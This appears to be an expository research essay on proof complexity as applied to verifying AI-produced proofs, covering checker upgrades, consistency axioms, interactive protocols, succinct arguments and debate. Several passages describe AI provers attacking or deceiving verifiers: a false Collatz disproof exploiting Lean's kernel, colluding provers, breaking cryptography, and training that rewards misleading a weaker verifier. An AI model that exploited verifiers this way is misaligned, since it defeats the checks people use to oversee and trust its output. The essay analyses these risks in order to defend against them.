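Suppose a verifier accepts proofs in a fixed theory T that proves only true statements. On tautologies, this verifier is the checker P(T). Now suppose someone, perhaps an AI system, offers a new checker Q with shorter proofs. If T proves that Q is sound, then P(T) p-simulates Q by the soundness lemma, so Q shortens proofs at most polynomially. If T does not prove that Q is sound, the users need some other reason to trust Q.

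The result so far is a theorem. The conjecture that no optimal checker exists would mean that a larger gain is always possible. If it is true, there is a sound checker Q that P(T) does not simulate, and T cannot prove that Q is sound. For each exponent c, some tautology then has a shortest P(T)-proof longer than the c-th power of the length of its shortest Q-proof. No single tautology can satisfy this for infinitely many c, because its shortest P(T)-proof has a fixed length, so Q has much shorter proofs of infinitely many tautologies.

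If the users adopt Q and add its soundness to T as an axiom, they have another fixed theory, and the same argument gives another sound checker that the new theory cannot match.

Monroe shows that the extra trust needed can always be a belief that some theory is consistent. If no optimal checker exists, there is a consistent theory U such that T has no polynomially long proofs of Con_U(n), the statement that no proof in U of length at most n reaches a contradiction. Adding the axiom Con(U), which says that U is consistent, to T gives a theory that proves Con_U(n) in about log n symbols. The new theory's checker therefore has short proofs of the corresponding propositional formulas, while T's checker, P(T), has none. The axiom is true because U is consistent, even if U proves some false statements.

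T also cannot prove that its checker, P(T), needs an upgrade. If T were inconsistent, every formula would have a P(T)-proof not much longer than the formula itself. So if T proved that some sequence of tautologies needs longer proofs, it would also prove its own consistency. Pudlák concludes that T cannot prove any lower bound on the length of P(T)-proofs that grows faster than linearly.

### A SAT algorithm with a correctness proof in Lean

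Suppose an AI system designs a fast algorithm M for recognizing tautologies and proves in Lean that M accepts only tautologies. The record of an accepting run can then serve as a proof, which makes M a new checker. The AI system doesn't have to prove anything about M's running time.

By the lemma, every formula that M accepts has a proof in Lean's logic that is at most polynomially longer than M's run. Suppose M accepts a formula after 10^9 steps and the length of the proof is the square of the length of the run. The Lean proof then has about 10^18 symbols, while an ordinary processor could carry out the run in about a second.

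An upgrade that the old verifier can certify may therefore be very valuable in practice, even though it counts as no gain in the theory. To benefit, the user has to run M directly, which means trusting the compiler and hardware to execute it correctly.

The 3-SAT algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a real example, because OpenAI published a Lean proof for its version of the algorithm. Everything that version establishes therefore already had a Lean proof before October 2026, at most polynomially longer than the algorithm's run, but nobody knew how to write these proofs.

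The AI system might instead offer an algorithm without a correctness proof. The lack of a proof doesn't necessarily mean that the algorithm is more powerful. Monroe gives the example of a program that outputs 1 if its input is a proof of a contradiction in T, and 0 otherwise. If T is consistent, the program always outputs 0, but T cannot prove this. Similarly, one could change M so that it also accepts any formula that comes with a Lean proof of a contradiction. If Lean's logic is consistent, the change has no effect, but Lean can no longer prove the program correct. Without a proof, users can't easily tell whether an algorithm is more powerful than the old verifier, badly written or wrong.

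### A kernel with a consistency axiom

Now let L be Lean's logic, and let the upgrade be the axiom Con(L), the statement that L is consistent. If L is consistent, it cannot prove this axiom. But accepting the axiom takes little extra trust. Anyone who believes that L proves only true statements about numbers must also believe that L is consistent, since a contradiction would prove "0 = 1".

Believing that a theory is consistent would not be enough to justify upgrading its checker. For example, let T be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". T is consistent, so P(T) is a sound checker. But T proves that Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction, and therefore that T, which includes Peano arithmetic, contains one too. Adding Con(T) to T produces an actual contradiction, so the upgraded checker accepts every formula and is useless.

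No one knows how much the axiom Con(L) shortens proofs of tautologies. Let L′ be L + Con(L). Theories of this kind have polynomially long proofs of their own finite consistency, and Pudlák conjectures that L has no polynomially long proofs of the finite consistency of L′. Monroe proves that neither L nor L′ can show the axiom to be useless in this respect, because L′ would then also prove its own consistency.

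Some other axioms provably do little to shorten proofs. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, considers a theory T that has short proofs of its own finite consistency, and a new axiom F. If the weak theory S^1_2 proves "if T is consistent, so is T + F", then P(T) simulates P(T + F). The continuum hypothesis, which ZFC can neither prove nor refute, should meet this condition, because Kurt Gödel found a mechanical way to turn any contradiction in ZFC plus the hypothesis into a contradiction in ZFC alone. Adding the hypothesis would therefore require no extra trust in consistency, and would shorten proofs of tautologies at most polynomially.

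The test works in only one direction. Monroe conjectured that a similar condition identifies exactly the axioms that gain little, but withdrew the conjecture because Hrubeš's self-referential sentence is a counterexample.

### How far the argument reaches

The dilemma concerns only the length of proofs. Everything that the old verifier correctly accepted remains established.

The dilemma is also asymptotic, which can make it misleading for proofs of realistic size. Suppose the users of T want to rely on a stronger theory U, and nobody will ever write a U-proof of more than 10^15 symbols. They could add the single axiom Con_U(10^15), which would provide all the consistency they need. In the theory of simulation this is no upgrade, because T already has a proof of this sentence, and the length of that proof, however large, is a constant. Monroe makes the same point about other axioms that a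 finite computation could confirm. In practice no one could write down T's proof of Con_U(10^15), so the users would still have to trust the axiom for other reasons.

The distinction between polynomial and larger gains can also mislead. If the old checker needs m^(log log m) symbols where the new one needs m, the gain is superpolynomial. But when m is a million, m^(log log m) is about m^4.3 (using base-2 logarithms), which is smaller than the polynomial m^10.

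The tautologies that have much shorter proofs in another proof system may be ones that nobody needs. If a program generates a sequence of formulas and ZFC proves that all of them are tautologies, then P(ZFC) has polynomially long proofs of each formula, as it does for the pigeonhole principle. So if a program generates a family that is hard for P(ZFC), ordinary mathematics cannot prove that every formula in it is a tautology. The known candidates for such families are statements about the consistency of strong theories, which seldom come up in engineering.

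Formulas that come from verifying a particular chip or neural network may have no general theorem behind them. Some could have short proofs only in a checker that ZFC cannot prove sound. They could just as well need long proofs in every checker, in which case upgrading the checker would not help.

An optimal checker may exist, and a verifier already in use might be one without anyone knowing it. But an optimal checker might not be p-optimal, in which case an AI system with a short proof in another checker would have no efficient way to translate it.

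Checking a verifier's optimality case by case would not work either. For a string x that no much shorter program outputs, let T_x be T with this fact about x added as an axiom. If P(T) is optimal, T has polynomially long proofs of the finite consistency of every T_x. Monroe shows that any fixed theory that proves only true statements can establish this for only finitely many x. Establishing it for x would show, assuming T is consistent, that x has no much shorter program, and Gregory Chaitin proved that a fixed theory can show this for only finitely many strings. A theory might still prove that if a theory is consistent, then T has polynomially long proofs of its finite consistency.

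For mathematics beyond propositional logic, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows, without relying on any conjecture, that every fixed verifier of this kind misses some true statements altogether. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) comes closest to applying such limits to AI. Hasan encodes a situation, an AI system's output and a safety policy as a string x, and proves that, for large n, a fixed theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and no program shorter than n outputs x".

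Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all complex cases of compliance. This does not follow, because a verifier can prove that x complies without proving anything about the programs that output x. For example, if every string that begins with 0 complies, a verifier can certify any such string by reading its first symbol, however complex the rest is.

### Adding axioms as the need arises

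A verifier does not have to be final. Lean already reports which axioms each theorem depends on, so a small fixed kernel could accept new axioms by name and let each user decide which to trust. If an axiom turned out to be false, people could find and withdraw the theorems that used it. The kernel's program would stay the same, and users could read every axiom added to what they must trust.

When an AI system offers a proof written for a new checker, its users could first ask for a proof, in the existing kernel, that the new checker is sound. If that proof exists, they can use the new checker for its speed. If it doesn't, they could ask which axiom would make such a proof possible, and whether S^1_2 proves that adding the axiom preserves consistency. An axiom that passes this test adds no new risk of contradiction, though it may still be false.

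If the conjecture is true, no program can choose the axioms once and for all. Suppose a program lists true axioms forever, and the verifier adopts them one by one. Together they form a single theory T, and a standard trick rewrites the list so that a program can recognize its members in polynomial time. P(T) then simulates the verifier at every stage, but some sound checker still has much shorter proofs than P(T). The same is true if the axioms come from an AI system that runs as a fixed program without further input. To keep up with the best checkers, the verifier would need information from outside any such program.

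Users can also rely on evidence about proofs of a limited length, since accepting a Q-proof of m symbols only requires knowing that Q makes no errors on proofs of that length. For m = 40, a computer could test all of the roughly 10^12 binary strings, as long as the formulas are small enough to check. For much longer proofs, the evidence is mostly experience. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, which supports its consistency for proofs of the size people write. This is weaker evidence about the much longer proofs AI agents could produce.

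Experience with a checker is even weaker evidence when the prover is looking for errors in it. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) raises the question of whether a proof could contain an attack on the verifier checking it. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that passed Lean's kernel in July 2026 contained such an attack.

Tests on random false formulas, as in Hirsch and Itsykson's procedure, have the same weakness, because an AI prover does not have to choose its formulas at random. An interactive verifier avoids this problem because it makes its random choices after the prover has committed to a formula.

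### Interactive proofs

In the sum-check protocol, which also underlies Khaniki's jump operator, the verifier asks a prover random questions about a polynomial that represents the formula. A strong enough prover can convince this fixed verifier of any tautology in time polynomial in the length of the formula. If the formula is not a tautology, the verifier accepts with only a tiny probability, whatever the prover does. Shamir's theorem extends this to all of PSPACE and is usually written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with such a protocol. For tautologies, the length of proofs would therefore never be a reason to replace the verifier.

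This does not contradict the conjecture, which compares checkers that read a written proof and never make an error. The record of a conversation is not a written proof, because a prover who knows the random questions in advance can forge the record. Suppose a formula has five satisfying assignments, two with the first variable false and three with it true, and the prover claims that there are none. The correct first polynomial is g(X) = 2 + X, since g(0) = 2 and g(1) = 3. A prover who knows that the verifier will choose r = 3 can send h(X) = 2X − 1, which passes the verifier's first test because h(0) + h(1) = 0. Since h(3) = g(3) = 5, the prover's remaining claims are true. For any other r, the prover would still have to defend a false claim.

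A verifier with fixed random numbers would accept false formulas, so it would not be a proof system in Cook and Reckhow's sense. Krajíček thinks allowing randomness substantially changes the basic problems of proof complexity.

The short conversation requires a lot of computation from the honest prover. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that provers in the standard protocols typically compute the whole truth table, which has about 2 × 10^90 rows for 300 variables. Having a short proof for some other checker does not spare the prover this work, because the protocol requires sums over the assignments. No protocol could make the honest prover fast on every formula unless NP problems have fast randomized algorithms. With such a protocol, a single computer could run both the prover and the verifier and quickly decide which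 formulas are tautologies.

A more modest aim is to add only a little work to an existing SAT algorithm. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues achieved this for a simplified version of the Davis–Putnam procedure, a 1960 method that uses resolution to eliminate variables one at a time. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to arbitrary resolution refutations by questioning two provers separately.

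The table gives rough estimates of the computing resources needed for a formula with 300 variables and 10,000 symbols whose refutation has 10^9 symbols. The estimates exclude constant factors and the work of finding the refutation.

| Method | Prover's work | Verifier's work |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the refutation | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| Sum-check protocol | 2 × 10^90 | 10^4 |
| One prover with a Davis–Putnam refutation | 9 × 10^13 | 10^5 |
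| Two provers with any resolution refutation | 3 × 10^11 | 10^4 |

Davis–Putnam refutations are usually much longer than those of modern solvers, so the third row makes that method look better than it is. In tests of the two-prover protocol on formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, the provers had an overhead of about 150 times relative to an ordinary solver. The verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional checker.

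The two provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but must not communicate during questioning, and the verifier cannot tell whether they do. Czerner and colleagues therefore consider such protocols suitable for catching errors but not for defending against an attacker. Anyone using two AI systems as the provers would have to reliably isolate them from each other.

The last two methods in the table require less work from the prover because they test a refutation in a particular proof system. The user has to trust that system, resolution, which is easy to do. A similar protocol for a stronger checker Q would show only that Q accepts some proof of the formula, so the user would also need a reason to trust Q. The sum-check protocol doesn't require trust in a proof system because it works with the formula directly, but its prover must do exponentially more work.

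### Succinct proofs

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is an ordinary proof rewritten with so much redundancy that a verifier can detect errors by reading a few random positions, although the rewritten proof is longer. Succinct arguments, known as SNARGs or SNARKs, also shorten what the prover sends, because the prover does the long computation and condenses the evidence into a small certificate. A laptop could use such a certificate to check that the two-petabyte Schur proof exists, but someone would first have to produce the full proof.

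Succinct proofs do not remove the need for a better checker. If the shortest P(T)-proof of a formula is too long for anyone to write, nobody can compute a certificate for that proof either. The prover could start from a short proof in a stronger checker Q, but the certificate would then show only that Q accepts a proof, so the user would have to trust Q as well.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) distinguish two guarantees in *How to Avoid Debate*. With statistical soundness, even a prover with unlimited computing power can almost never get a false statement accepted. Computational soundness guarantees this only for provers that run in polynomial time. SNARKs offer computational soundness, so certificates for false statements may exist, and security depends on their being too hard to find. A verifier that relies on this hardness is not a proof system in Cook and Reckhow's sense, and an AI prover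 that could break the underlying cryptography could deceive it.

It would also be prudent to keep the original proof, so that after an error like those in Lean's kernel in 2026, people can recheck it with a corrected kernel. They could not do this with only a certificate that the faulty kernel had accepted the proof.

### Claims that depend on human judgement

Much of what people want from an AI system is not a formal statement. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract in which a person would have to judge every passage. They treat the person as an oracle that the verifier can consult only rarely, because human judgement is scarce.

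Standard interactive proofs do not work with an arbitrary oracle, and Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no method works for all computations that use one. If changing any one of the oracle's answers changes the result, the verifier may have to check every answer.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, avoids this problem by having two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions. The two must be about equally capable, and one of them must be truthful. A dishonest debater may also present an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

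Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough if the result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the judgements change. The verifier then needs about 1/ε judgements. If a contract requires 10,000 judgements and the verdict can tolerate errors in 1% of them, about 100 are enough, ignoring constant factors and the security level. One way to make a task this tolerant is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, a single query is enough.

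These guarantees require a verifier that follows its protocol exactly. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) applies the idea to machine-learning systems, but warns that the theoretical guarantees are weaker there and that the methods should not count as ensuring safety. Its training method also rewards a powerful prover for at least partly misleading a weaker verifier, which could produce systems that are good at manipulating people.
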